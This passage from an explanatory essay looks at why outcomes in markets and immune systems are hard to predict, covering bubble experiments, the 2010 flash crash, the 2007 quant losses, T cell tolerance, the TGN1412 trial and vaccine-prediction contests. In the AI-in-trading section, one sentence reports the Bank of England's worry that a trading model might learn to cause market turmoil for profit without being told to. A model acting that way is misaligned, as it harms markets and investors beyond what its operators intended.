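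Experience had the largest effect. Groups who came back for a third session traded at close to the true value, and each share changed hands less than twice on average, compared with nearly six times among beginners. The original evidence came from only three such markets in the basic design. Huber, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025), in *Do Experimental Asset Market Results Replicate?*, later repeated several well-known experiments with 1,544 people in 166 markets. The finding that experience reduces bubbles was one of only 3 that held up, out of 14 that had originally been statistically significant.

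Experience in one market may not carry over to a different one, though. In *Thar She Blows*, Hussam, Porter and Smith (2008) let traders learn to price a share correctly, then gave them much more cash and made the dividends more uncertain, and the bubbles came back. In *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles*, Kopányi-Peuker and Weber (2018) used a share whose value stayed at 125 points and did not tell traders exactly when the market would close. Large bubbles appeared in all three rounds, even when the traders knew the share's value. In the usual experiment, the last period is announced and the share is worthless at the end, so traders may be learning when to sell more than what a share is worth.

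Real markets also keep gaining new traders. In *Bubbles and Experience*, Dufwenberg, Lindqvist and Moore (2005) found that even a minority of experienced traders made bubbles much smaller. In a later experiment, published under the same main title, a third or two-thirds of the traders were replaced each time the market restarted, and bubbles were not significantly smaller by the third round. The two findings are hard to reconcile in detail, but both imply that an observer needs to know who is in the market as well as what they are trading.

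These bubbles are partly predictable, because the 1988 paper gives readers reason to expect one when beginners trade this kind of share. Porter and Smith report that a mathematical model fitted to one earlier bubble predicted the peak price in nine others with errors of 1 to 20 per cent, using only the share's value and the opening price. The remaining uncertainty was mostly about what each trader expected the others to do, so the unpredictability again came from missing facts about the parts. The experiments can't show how often real prices are bubbles, because a laboratory market has perhaps nine traders and no news, and outside the laboratory nobody announces the true value before trading begins.

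### The flash crash, minute by minute

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in about half an hour. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the episode in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, published that September. The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was then worth about $55,000.

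Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts, and by 2:30 p.m. the value of waiting orders to buy the E-Mini had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. It used a program that aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

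| New York time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2:32 | The program starts selling. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, are among the first buyers. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The high-frequency traders start selling what they have bought. The E-Mini falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts rapidly back and forth. The price falls by another 1.7 per cent. |
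| 2:45:28 | The exchange automatically pauses trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise. |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes selling, while prices are rising fast. |
| 3:00 | Most individual shares are back near their earlier prices. |

Trading was most extreme in the fifteen seconds before the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' calculation that high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in that time, about half of all trading, but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. The regulators called this a "hot potato" effect. Trading volume was high, but hardly anyone was willing to hold the contracts. Waiting orders to buy had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level.

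The selling spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between two prices for essentially the same thing. When the E-Mini became cheaper than the shares in the index, they bought the E-Mini and sold the shares, or funds that held them. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares then paused their automated trading because they could not tell whether the prices were real. Daly writes in *The Telltale Trade* that firms that usually fill small investors' orders themselves began to send some of them to the exchanges instead. Some orders met only the placeholder prices that dealers had entered because a rule required them to always quote a price. Shares in some large companies sold for a penny, and others for $100,000. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their levels moments earlier. The exchanges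 later cancelled these trades.

### Who caused it?

The regulators gave the large sale a central role in their account. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange where the E-Mini trades, disputed this the next day. The 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the 5.7 million traded that day, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. The company regarded the orders as legitimate and consistent with normal practice, and said its five-second pause gave buyers time to return.

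These percentages make the sale look smaller than it was. If two fast traders pass the same contract back and forth ten times, the volume rises by ten, but neither has held the contract for more than a second. It is better to compare the sale with the number of contracts people were willing to keep, and by that measure it was very large. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes official findings that it was the largest change in any trader's E-Mini position in a single day that year.

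Kirilenko and colleagues had records that identified the account behind every E-Mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders traded heavily and held little on 6 May, as they had on the previous three days, so they concluded that these traders did not cause the crash. A large, brief imbalance had appeared between long-term sellers and long-term buyers, and other traders would make up the difference only at a much lower price. Kyle, in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, adds that high-frequency traders held too few contracts to cause the crash or prevent it.

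But Kyle also describes how the fast traders made things worse. The program sold a fixed share of recent volume, so it sold faster when the fast traders passed contracts among themselves. If they traded an extra 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell 900 more in the next, although no new buyer had appeared. Those sales would give the fast traders more contracts to pass around, which would raise the volume again. This positive feedback loop arose between two sets of rules that each worked tolerably on an ordinary day.

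Asking what would have happened if something had been different is therefore more useful than asking whether fast traders caused the crash. The fund company had carried out a sale at least as large in 2009, and there was no crash. That sale took price and time into account as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May, the program sold more than half its contracts after the market had hit bottom, while prices were recovering. So neither the size of the order nor the program's rule was enough by itself to produce a crash. The number of other people who wanted to buy at that moment also mattered.

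The official findings did not mention Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London. In 2015, American authorities charged him with placing large orders to sell E-Mini contracts that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to spoofing, the offence of placing such orders. On 6 May, he withdrew the last of these orders shortly before the steepest fall. They may have made buyers more cautious, but he had placed similar orders on many other days without a crash, so it is hard to say how much they contributed to this one.

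Nobody could have known all this on the day, because the program's rule and Sarao's intention to cancel were private. The regulators needed nearly five months and the records of many firms to explain less than half an hour of trading. The crash is therefore a clear case of unpredictability caused by unknown facts about the parts. Even someone who knew every trader's rules and positions might have needed to simulate the market second by second, and chance differences in timing may also have mattered, but we can't separate these obstacles using the record. Unlike Music Lab, which had eight worlds to compare, the crash is a single history, so its record can't show whether prices would have recovered without the five-second pause or how likely a crash was when the sale began.

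### August 2007

A crash can also begin with selling that nobody outside notices. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost heavily over three days, even though the American stock market as a whole rose on the first two. The funds were supposed to be safe from market swings because they held hundreds of shares they expected to do well and bet against hundreds of others.

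Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, investigated in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007). The funds kept their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same general type with public share prices. Every day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. For each of N shares, the size of the position was

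w = −(1/N) × (the share's return − the average return)

If shares rose 1 per cent on average, a share that rose 3 per cent received a negative position, and one that fell 1 per cent received a positive position of the same size. The positions always add to zero, so there is no profit or loss if every share rises by the same percentage.

In 2006, the strategy's daily returns had a standard deviation of about half a per cent. In 2007, it lost 1.16 per cent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 per cent on Wednesday and 2.86 per cent on Thursday, then gained 5.92 per cent on Friday. Funds that used such strategies borrowed heavily to increase their profits. With $4 of shares and $4 of opposite bets for every dollar of its own, a fund would have lost about 27 per cent of its money by Thursday evening. It would have made most of that back on Friday, unless it had already closed its positions to limit its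 losses.

Khandani and Lo proposed that one or more large funds had closed their positions in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Selling the shares they owned pushed those prices down, and buying back the shares they had bet against pushed those prices up. Any other fund with similar positions lost money on both. Some of those funds then reduced their positions to limit their risk or satisfy their lenders, which moved prices further in the same direction. This is the same spiral as in the model of funds that borrow up to a limit, but it can happen while the overall market is calm.

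Each fund's risk had looked small when its managers considered it alone. They estimated possible losses from past price movements, and they could sell their own holdings without much effect on prices. But past prices are a poor guide when twenty funds own the same shares and all have to sell in one afternoon, and no fund could see the others' positions. The risk grew as the strategies' success attracted more funds. The simulated strategy's average daily profit before costs fell from 1.38 per cent in 1995 to 0.13 per cent in 2007 as a result, so funds had to borrow more to earn the same return.

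In August 2007, no one knew how far the funds' holdings overlapped. A regulator that collected every fund's positions could have measured the overlap and seen the danger, but it still would not have known which fund would sell first or when. Khandani and Lo called their explanation a hypothesis. They inferred the funds' behaviour from a strategy they wrote themselves, and several combinations of sellers could have produced the same losses. In a second paper in 2011, they found that portfolios built on other common methods of choosing shares had already begun to lose money in July. This fits with funds gradually selling similar holdings, but the evidence is still indirect.

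### What regulators found about AI in trading

If many firms use similar AI models, their trades could overlap even if their managers don't copy one another. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for dangers to the British financial system, examined this in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025). It thought AI could make markets more efficient by helping traders process information. But it also thought firms relying on similar models or data might take the same positions and then sell together under stress, and that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to make it more likely without being told to.

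The committee could draw on a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the firms used AI. Only 2 per cent of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions, but the three most common outside suppliers of models made up 44 per cent of all those the firms named. The survey covered the whole financial industry, including uses such as fraud detection, so it does not measure how much trading depends on the same few models.

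In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the world's largest economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what would happen, and called for stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

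These are warnings about what could happen, not records of an AI crash. Firms that share a model may still trade differently. One may be a pension fund that invests for decades and another a dealer that sells everything by evening, and they also give their models different data and instructions. How much their trading overlaps is again unknown, but a supervisor could measure it by giving several firms' trading models the same simulated news and counting how many sell, then repeating the test with the news slightly changed. Such repeated tests were impossible with the traders of May 2010.

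## Laboratory and clinical evidence from the immune system

Researchers can change one part of an immune system and see what happens, whereas regulators cannot rerun a market crash without the fast traders. Immunologists breed mice that lack one type of cell, move cells between animals, or mix human cells in a dish. They have learned a great deal from decades of this work about how individual immune cells behave. Even so, a 2006 drug trial in London went wrong in a way that nobody running it had expected.

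### Random receptors and clonal selection

Humans have about 20,000 genes for proteins, too few to provide a ready-made receptor for every germ. Developing lymphocytes instead assemble their receptor genes from smaller segments. An antibody, for example, has heavy and light chains. For the heavy chain, a B cell joins one of about 40 V segments to one of about 23 D segments and one of 6 J segments, more or less at random, which allows about 5,500 combinations. Light chains have only V and J segments, which allow about 320. Pairing heavy and light chains gives nearly 1.8 million possible receptors. Far more variety comes from the joints between segments, where enzymes trim some DNA letters and insert others at random.

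T cells assemble their receptors in the same way. Wortel, Keşmir and colleagues (2020) write in *Is T Cell Negative Selection a Learning Algorithm?* that this process can produce more than 10¹⁵ different T cell receptors, while a person has at least 10 million different T cells. Each person therefore carries a small random sample of the possible receptors, and even identical twins carry mostly different ones.

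In 1957 the Australian immunologist Macfarlane Burnet explained how random receptors could produce a useful response. In his theory of clonal selection, each lymphocyte has only one kind of receptor, and a germ causes only the few with a fitting receptor to divide. The chemist Linus Pauling had proposed a rival theory in 1940, in which antibodies fold around a germ's molecules as if around a mould, which would let one cell make antibodies of many shapes. In 1958 Gustav Nossal and Joshua Lederberg injected rats with two strains of *Salmonella* and tested single cells in tiny drops of liquid. Each cell that made antibody acted against only one of the two strains, as expected from Burnet's theory.

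In clonal selection, the body adapts because its mix of immune cells changes, without any cell working out what a germ looks like. A market can change in the same way when successful traders grow richer and unsuccessful ones leave.

### Affinity maturation

B cells can also improve their receptors during an infection. Some of them gather in temporary clusters in the lymph nodes, called germinal centres, and go through a repeated cycle:

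1. A B cell divides, and an enzyme mutates its receptor genes at a rate of about one change per thousand DNA letters, roughly a million times the normal rate.
2. The daughter cells try to pick up pieces of the germ, which other cells hold on their surfaces. Cells with tighter-binding receptors pick up more.
3. Each B cell displays peptides from whatever it has picked up. Helper T cells give survival signals to the B cells that display the most.
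4. B cells that get no help die. The others go through the cycle again, or leave to make antibody or become memory cells.

The cycle resembles Holland's genetic algorithm, except that B cells mutate but do not crossbreed. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but a rare good one spreads quickly. Suppose one B cell in a hundred has an improved receptor and leaves four times as many descendants per cycle as the others. Its descendants make up 39 per cent of the population after three cycles and 91 per cent after five.

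Immunologists call the result affinity maturation. In 1964 Herman Eisen and Gregory Siskind injected rabbits with a chemical and found that the antibodies the rabbits made weeks later bound the chemical much more tightly than the early ones. Nobody can predict which mutation will occur in which cell, but the average improvement is regular enough that vaccine schedules leave weeks or months between doses to allow for it. How strongly a particular person will respond to a vaccine is harder to predict, and researchers have held contests to test how well it can be done.

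### The puzzle of tolerance

Some random receptors bind the body's own tissues, but the immune system must not attack those tissues. This lack of attack is called tolerance, and T cells acquire part of it in the thymus, a small organ behind the breastbone. Cells there display peptides from the body's own proteins, called self-peptides, and a developing T cell that binds one too strongly usually dies. This removal is called negative selection, and computer scientists have copied it to detect unusual activity on computers.

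Thymus cells make proteins that otherwise occur only in organs such as the pancreas. The AIRE gene switches on production of many of them. People born without a working copy of AIRE develop APS1, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks several organs. This shows that negative selection helps prevent autoimmune disease.

However, the thymus can't test each T cell against every self-peptide. Mora and Walczak note in *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* that a mouse T cell spends only four or five days in the thymus and meets about 500 of the cells that display peptides. They cite an estimate that it is tested against fewer than 7,000 self-peptides in that time, at most about a tenth of those the body can display.

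Some self-reactive T cells escape negative selection. In 2015 the immunologist Mark Davis and his colleagues looked for T cells that recognise a peptide encoded on the Y chromosome, which is foreign to women but not to men. Complete negative selection would have left men with no such cells, but on average they had a third as many as women. The men's cells were harder to activate, but they responded to a strong enough stimulus. Healthy people therefore carry many T cells that could attack their own bodies, and immunologists have several explanations for why these cells seldom do.

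### Generalising from a sample

One possibility is that a T cell can learn enough from the peptides it meets to be safe around those it never meets. Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling*, tested this idea with a mathematical model. A T cell in the model survives only if it never samples a self-peptide that its receptor binds. The probability of this is

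(1 − T)^k

Here T is the fraction of peptides displayed in the thymus, weighted by abundance, that the receptor binds, and k is the number of peptides the cell samples, counting repeats. Each sampled peptide has probability 1 − T of not binding the receptor, and the cell survives only if none of the k peptides binds.

Suppose a T cell takes 100,000 samples, covering about 58,000 different peptides. If its receptor binds 1 in 20,000 of the peptides on display, its chance of survival is (1 − 0.00005)^100,000, or about 0.7 per cent. If its receptor binds only 1 in a million, the chance is about 90 per cent. If 1,000 cells of each kind enter the thymus, about 7 of the more dangerous kind and 905 of the less dangerous kind will survive. Only a little over half the cells die, but if each peptide is as common in the thymus as in the rest of the body, the average survivor is about 95 per cent less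 reactive to the body than the average cell that entered.

Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern with realistic numbers. When each T cell encountered 60,000 different self-peptides, or 14 per cent of the total, negative selection removed 58 per cent of the self-reactive cells but cut reactivity to the body by 91.6 per cent. A sample of 5 per cent cut it by more than 80 per cent, and a sample of 23 per cent by more than 95 per cent. They conclude that sampling 10 per cent of self-peptides is enough to avoid reactivity to 90 per cent of the self-peptides in the rest of the body. This protection is incomplete, since the typical self-peptide in the model could still bind 107 kinds of receptor after negative selection, down from 1,632.

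Generalisation works in the model for two reasons. First, the thymus resembles the rest of the body. Peptides common in one were usually common in the other, with a correlation of 0.76, and only 0.6 per cent of self-peptides were missing from the thymus. Second, a receptor binds many similar peptides, typically about 1,000 of the 64 million in the model. A T cell killed for binding one self-peptide therefore cannot go on to attack another that it never met in the thymus. When each receptor could bind only one peptide, negative selection gave almost no protection. Self-peptides also resemble one another, so a receptor that best fits one of them binds 44 others on average, compared with 12 if self-peptides were scattered at random.

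To test the model against a real disease, APS1, Meyer and colleagues removed the peptides that depend on AIRE from the simulated thymus. This made some T cells more likely to survive. Those cells tended to target tissues that APS1 affects, and their targets included 19 of 21 proteins that the immune system is known to attack in patients. The overlap is less striking given the very large number of targets these T cells had, and about 3% of random sets of 21 proteins would have overlapped as much.

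The main result also depends on how many peptides a T cell encounters. Meyer and colleagues estimated 20,000 to 200,000, on the basis that it meets about five displaying cells an hour for two days, each displaying 100 to 3,000 different peptides. Protection would be weaker if the older estimate of fewer than 7,000 is right. The rule for predicting which peptides a receptor binds is also uncertain. For the main analysis, Meyer and colleagues fitted it to laboratory data on just ten receptors, and its predictions were only moderately accurate.

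### Is there a rule for telling self from foreign?

Mayer, Russo and colleagues (2022), in *How different are self and nonself?*, compared peptides of nine amino acids from human proteins with those from viruses, bacteria and parasites. They found that self-peptides share few features that germs' peptides lack, and that human and viral peptides are almost indistinguishable statistically. T cells therefore have little basis for sorting unfamiliar peptides the way someone who has seen a few hundred photographs of dogs and cats can sort new ones. Suppose self-peptides outnumber foreign ones by ten to one, and the immune system attacks only peptides that look so foreign that it misses 999 of every 1,000 foreign ones. About half its targets would still be self-peptides.

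Mayer and colleagues concluded that the immune system has to memorise self-peptides as a list. This is possible because the human body makes only about 10 million of the 500 billion possible peptides of nine amino acids, so T cells can recognise foreign peptides among the rest. But more than 1 per cent of viral peptides differ from a human one by only one amino acid.

Wortel and colleagues reached a similar view by simulating negative selection on languages. They deleted simulated receptors that matched any of several hundred six-letter strings of English, and the surviving receptors reacted more often to Xhosa, a South African language, than to new English strings. But this training could not distinguish the English of one book from that of another. Human and HIV peptides overlapped even more than modern and medieval English, so training on randomly chosen human peptides barely helped. Training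 on a less repetitive selection of peptides worked much better, though nobody has shown that the thymus selects peptides this way.

These findings do not directly conflict with the result of Meyer and colleagues, because not attacking unseen self-peptides is a different task from telling them apart from foreign ones. Negative selection could prevent attacks on the body by removing every receptor that binds anything similar to a self-peptide, but the immune system would then miss viruses whose peptides resemble the body's own. Meyer and colleagues showed that about as many receptors recognised random peptides after negative selection as before. However, viral peptides resemble self-peptides more than random peptides do, so this result does not show that T cells can still recognise viruses.

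The model is even compatible with T cells collectively memorising a list of self-peptides. Nearly every self-peptide appears somewhere in the thymus, and each T cell samples a different subset, so the population can cover the list although no single cell encounters all of it.

Meyer and colleagues disagree with Mora and Walczak, who took the lack of a rule to mean that T cells need to check self-peptides comprehensively. Mora and Walczak thought that similarities between self-peptides might halve the number to check, whereas Meyer and colleagues found that checking a tenth is enough for most purposes. The estimates differ partly because Meyer and colleagues give common peptides more weight than rare ones. A T cell that attacks a rare self-peptide adds little to their measure of reactivity, but it might still cause disease.

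### Quorum sensing

Another explanation is that a few self-reactive T cells can do little harm by themselves. Thomas Butler, Mehran Kardar and Arup Chakraborty proposed in 2013 that T cells respond fully only when enough of them recognise the same peptide. Activated T cells release signalling proteins called cytokines and can sense the concentration around them, which indirectly indicates how many other cells are active. Biologists call this quorum sensing, and it resembles the thresholds in Granovetter's model of a riot.

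Negative selection leaves fewer T cells for self-peptides than for foreign ones. Mora and Walczak report estimates that 10 to 30 T cells recognise a typical self-peptide and 50 to 100 recognise a foreign one, so requiring a quorum of about 40 T cells for a response would separate the two. They compare this to Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each of 101 jurors independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. T cells are not fully independent, because if the thymus displays very little of some self-peptide, most of the T cells that recognise it will escape negative selection together.

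In experiments with mouse cells in a dish, what a T cell becomes depends partly on how many of its neighbours are active, which supports the basic idea. But Mora and Walczak object that a fixed quorum cannot work alone, because the number of T cells that recognise a peptide before negative selection varies by a factor of ten or even a hundred. Suppose 200 T cells recognise a certain self-peptide and negative selection removes half of them. That leaves 100, the same number as for a foreign peptide that started with 100 and lost none, so a quorum of 40 would allow an attack on both.

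The objection is weaker if negative selection removes more than half the cells. In the comparison of men and women, selection removed about two-thirds, which would leave 67 of the 200, still above the quorum. In the model of Meyer and colleagues, it cut the typical number of receptors for a self-peptide by a factor of 15, which would leave only 13. But if 1,000 T cells initially recognized a self-peptide, the same cut would still leave 67. Quorum sensing probably reduces mistakes, but the body needs some other way to restrain the remaining cells.

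### Regulatory T cells

Regulatory T cells suppress other immune cells. In 1995 the immunologist Shimon Sakaguchi and his colleagues removed T cells carrying a surface marker called CD25 from a sample of mouse T cells, then gave the rest to mice that had no T cells of their own. The mice developed autoimmune disease in several organs unless they also received the cells with CD25.

In 2001 Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and their colleagues traced a fatal autoimmune disease in mice to a gene they named *Foxp3*. Mutations in the human version cause IPEX, a severe disease that usually appears in baby boys. Two years later, Sakaguchi and others showed that the gene controls the development of regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

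Regulatory T cells usually react to self-peptides more strongly than other T cells do. When an immune response begins, they multiply along with the attacking cells, use up a cytokine those cells need, and make some of them unresponsive. Mora and Walczak suggest that this negative feedback makes the immune system respond more to changes in the amount of a peptide than to the amount itself. A self-peptide that is always present stimulates both attacking and regulatory cells, and they stay in balance. A virus that multiplies within days stimulates the attacking cells before the regulatory cells catch up.

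Mora and Walczak acknowledge gaps in this account. Cytomegalovirus, which infects many people for life without symptoms, provides steady stimulation, yet a growing share of T cells responds to it. Regulatory T cells also make up only 5 to 10 per cent of their class of T cells, and nobody has worked out whether that is enough to control all the self-reactive T cells.

The evidence that regulatory T cells matter is stronger than the evidence for a quorum, because removing them causes disease and restoring them prevents it. The loss of AIRE provides similar evidence for negative selection. The evidence for quorum sensing comes mainly from calculations and cultured cells. The explanations are also compatible, because regulatory T cells can raise the number of attacking cells needed to start a response, for example by using up a cytokine.

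A complete list of someone's T cell receptors would therefore not be enough to predict whether they will develop an autoimmune disease. We would also need to know how many of each kind of cell they have, how common each self-peptide is, and whether their regulatory T cells work. Some of these facts are very informative. If a boy inherits a badly damaged *FOXP3* gene, for example, doctors can predict severe autoimmune disease without simulating his T cells.

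### Jerne's network

In 1974 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed a much more ambitious account of regulation. Random assembly gives the tip of each antibody a new shape, and Jerne argued that other antibodies in the same body would recognise that shape. Those antibodies would be recognised in turn, so they would all form a network whose members stimulate and suppress one another even without an infection. A germ would disturb the network's balance, and the immune response would be the way the network adjusts.

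Immunologists soon found antibodies that bind other antibodies, and injecting animals with them could strengthen or weaken particular immune responses. Jerne shared the Nobel Prize in 1984, partly for his theories. But researchers could not show that the network controls ordinary immune responses, and it was hard to say what result would refute the theory. Most immunologists lost interest in the following decade, as they learned more about how T cells, cytokines and other signals regulate a response. Jerne was right that immune cells regulate one another, but they do it mostly by other means. Interactions found in a complex system do not necessarily explain its behaviour, because some have little effect.

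### The TGN1412 trial

To become active, a T cell normally needs both a peptide that fits its receptor and a confirming signal from another immune cell, which it receives through a surface molecule called CD28. TGN1412 was an antibody that bound CD28 and could activate T cells even when their receptors had bound nothing. The German company TeGenero hoped that it would multiply regulatory T cells and so treat autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. A similar antibody had done this in rats.

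On 13 March 2006, at a private research unit at Northwick Park Hospital in London, six healthy men received infusions of the antibody TGN1412 and two others received a harmless salt solution. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues (2006), who later treated the six in intensive care, describe their reactions in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody*. Most of the six had severe headaches after about an hour, and all had inflammation throughout the body within 90 minutes. After eight hours, the typical number of lymphocytes in their blood had fallen by 97 per cent. Within 16 hours, their lungs and kidneys were failing. All six survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

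The men had suffered a cytokine storm. Activated immune cells release cytokines, some of which activate more cells, and this positive feedback can overwhelm the signals that normally limit a response. The unit had started the infusions only ten minutes apart, which was too soon to see one man's reaction before starting the next infusion. An expert group that investigated the trial recommended leaving enough time between volunteers in future trials.

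Yiu, Graham and Stengel (2012), in *Dynamics of a Cytokine Storm*, later fitted equations to the levels of nine cytokines in the men's blood. In the full version, each cytokine could speed up or slow down the production of every other one. The curves matched the measurements well, which suggests that even a violent response can follow fairly simple equations. But the final fit had 90 adjustable numbers and covered a single episode, during which the men were also receiving powerful drugs, so it does not show that anyone could have predicted the storm.

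### Why the animal tests gave no warning

TeGenero had tested the drug on two species of macaque monkey. Weißmüller, Kronhart and colleagues (2016), in *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model*, report that the monkeys had received up to 500 times the human dose without signs of harm. After the trial, *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* compared the CD28 of 25 macaques with the human version. The part outside the cell, where the drug attaches, was identical. TGN1412 bound human and monkey T cells equally well, but it did not trigger the usual chemical signal inside the monkey cells.

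The main explanation came four years after the trial and concerns which cells carry CD28. Effector memory T cells have met their target before and can release cytokines quickly. In humans, many of them carry CD28, so TGN1412 can activate them. In macaques, T cells lose CD28 as they mature into this type, so the drug could not activate the cells that probably caused the cytokine storm in the trial. Laboratory rodents were misleading for a different reason. They live in very clean cages and meet few germs, so they have few effector memory T cells.

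The monkeys' tolerance of a high dose was therefore falsely reassuring. A dose 500 times smaller is safe for humans only if monkeys respond to the drug in roughly the same way. Weißmüller and colleagues showed how much the choice of cells matters by putting human immune cells into mice that had no lymphocytes of their own. They gave the mice 1.6 times the dose from the London trial, adjusted for body size. About 60 per cent of the human immune cells vanished from the blood, human cytokines appeared, and the mice became severely ill within two to six hours. This test would have revealed the danger in 2006, although by 2016 the researchers knew what to look for.

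Much of the surprise therefore came from not knowing which human cells carried CD28. Once that was known, people could see the danger without an exact simulation of the immune system. Nothing about the cytokine storm suggests that it could not, in principle, have been derived from the properties of the immune system's parts.

But the missing CD28 may be only part of the explanation. An antibody is shaped like a Y, with two arms that bind its target and a stem, called the Fc region, that can attach to Fc receptors on other immune cells. Chenoweth, Esparon and colleagues (2023), in *Mutation of the TGN1412 anti‐CD28 monoclonal antibody lower hinge*, altered the stem of TGN1412 and added each version to human blood cells. A version that could not attach to any Fc receptor still bound CD28 but no longer made the cells release cytokines. Versions that could attach to only one type of Fc receptor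 still triggered the release. Apparently a neighbouring cell has to hold the antibodies in place so that they pull many CD28 molecules together. The storm therefore depended on a second type of cell as well as on T cells with CD28.

This experiment was done in a dish, and what happened in the volunteers is less certain. A later paper on cancer treatment, *Enhancement of CD117-Targeted Bispecific T-cell Engagement by CD33-Targeted Bispecific T-cell Costimulation*, says only that Fc receptors "might have" helped. The two explanations are compatible, because a T cell needs CD28 to respond to TGN1412 and may also need suitable neighbours.

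Hale (2024), in *Living in LALA land?*, argues that researchers underestimated the role of Fc receptors despite earlier warnings. An earlier antibody against T cells, OKT3, had caused severe cytokine release two decades before. In 1996 Hale's own team had found that an antibody with the same type of stem as TGN1412 could make patients' cells release cytokines, a result that Hale thinks was largely forgotten. Hale also writes that TeGenero's brochure for investigators contained a graph of human T cells releasing large amounts of cytokines in response to TGN1412, but that the public and the expert group received a version without the graph, which came out only after years of litigation. Hale works for a company that specialises in altering antibody stems, and this report has no independent confirmation of the account of the brochure. If this account is right, the people planning the trial already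 had access to some of the facts needed to predict the danger but did not see what those facts implied.

Drug designers have since made use of both explanations. *A B7-H3–Targeted CD28 Bispecific Antibody Enhances the Activity of Anti–PD-1* describes a cancer drug that also binds CD28, but weakly and at only one site, and whose stem is altered so that Fc receptors cannot cluster it. TGN1412 returned to trials under a new name. In 2014 the German immunologist Thomas Hünig and his colleagues reported that small doses activated mainly regulatory T cells in human blood cells that had first been kept crowded together in a dish for two days. They then gave healthy volunteers doses starting at a thousandth of the London dose. The volunteers' blood showed a rise in an anti-inflammatory cytokine but no cytokine storm, as the researchers had expected from the dish experiments.

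## Contests to predict vaccine responses, life outcomes and markets

Researchers explained the TGN1412 disaster after they knew the outcome. Such explanations are hard to judge, because someone who knows the outcome can usually find facts that fit it. In a prediction contest, the organisers give every team the same data, keep some of the outcomes secret, and score predictions against those outcomes, so no team has the benefit of hindsight.

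Secrecy matters most when there are many measurements and few people. In a contest on vaccine responses, for example, teams had 11,660 kinds of measurement on 96 people. Even if none were related to the response, about one in twenty, or nearly 600, would appear to be by the usual statistical standard. A model built from them would fit the 96 people well and fail on anyone new. Having many teams also helps, since one team may fail only because it chose a poor method.

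If every team fails, though, it is hard to know why, because different causes could produce the same scores. The outcome may depend on chance events that nobody could have foreseen, or on facts that the organisers did not measure. The data may also include the right facts but cover too few people to show how those facts affect the outcome. A contest therefore directly tests only how well people can predict something with the data and methods they have, not how well anyone ever could.

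### Responses to a whooping cough booster

Researchers led from the La Jolla Institute for Immunology in California run a series of contests called CMI-PB (Computational Models of Immunity to Pertussis Booster). They take blood from volunteers before and after a booster vaccination against whooping cough (pertussis). Teams see the measurements from before the vaccination and use them to rank the volunteers by their expected measurements afterwards. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is exactly right, 0 if it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 if it is exactly backwards.

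*A multi-omics systems vaccinology resource to develop and test computational models* (Shinde, Soldevila and colleagues, 2024) describes the first contest, a rehearsal among the project's own members. The teams trained their models on data from 60 people and predicted the responses of 36 others. One team collected 24 models from published research on other vaccines, such as influenza and yellow fever. An earlier paper, *A systems vaccinology resource to develop and test computational models of immunity* (Shinde, Soldevila and colleagues, 2023), reports that only three of the 24 made a significant prediction on any antibody task. The best of them used only the person's age. New models did much better if they were trained on the whooping cough data and included each person's starting level of whatever they had to predict.

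*Putting computational models of immunity to the test* (Shinde, Willemsen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the second contest, which ended in January 2024. The organisers compared 49 models, 25 of them submitted by contestants, using data from 96 people for training and 21 for testing. The models had to predict how people would rank on three measurements after vaccination: antibodies against a pertussis toxin, the share of white blood cells that were monocytes, and the activity of *CCL3*, a gene involved in inflammation. A separate task for each measurement was to rank people by how much it had changed.

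| Measurement | Models that significantly predicted the level | Models that significantly predicted the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibodies, day 14 | 7 | 20 |
| Monocytes, day 1 | 11 | 2 |
| *CCL3* activity, day 3 | 11 | 0 |

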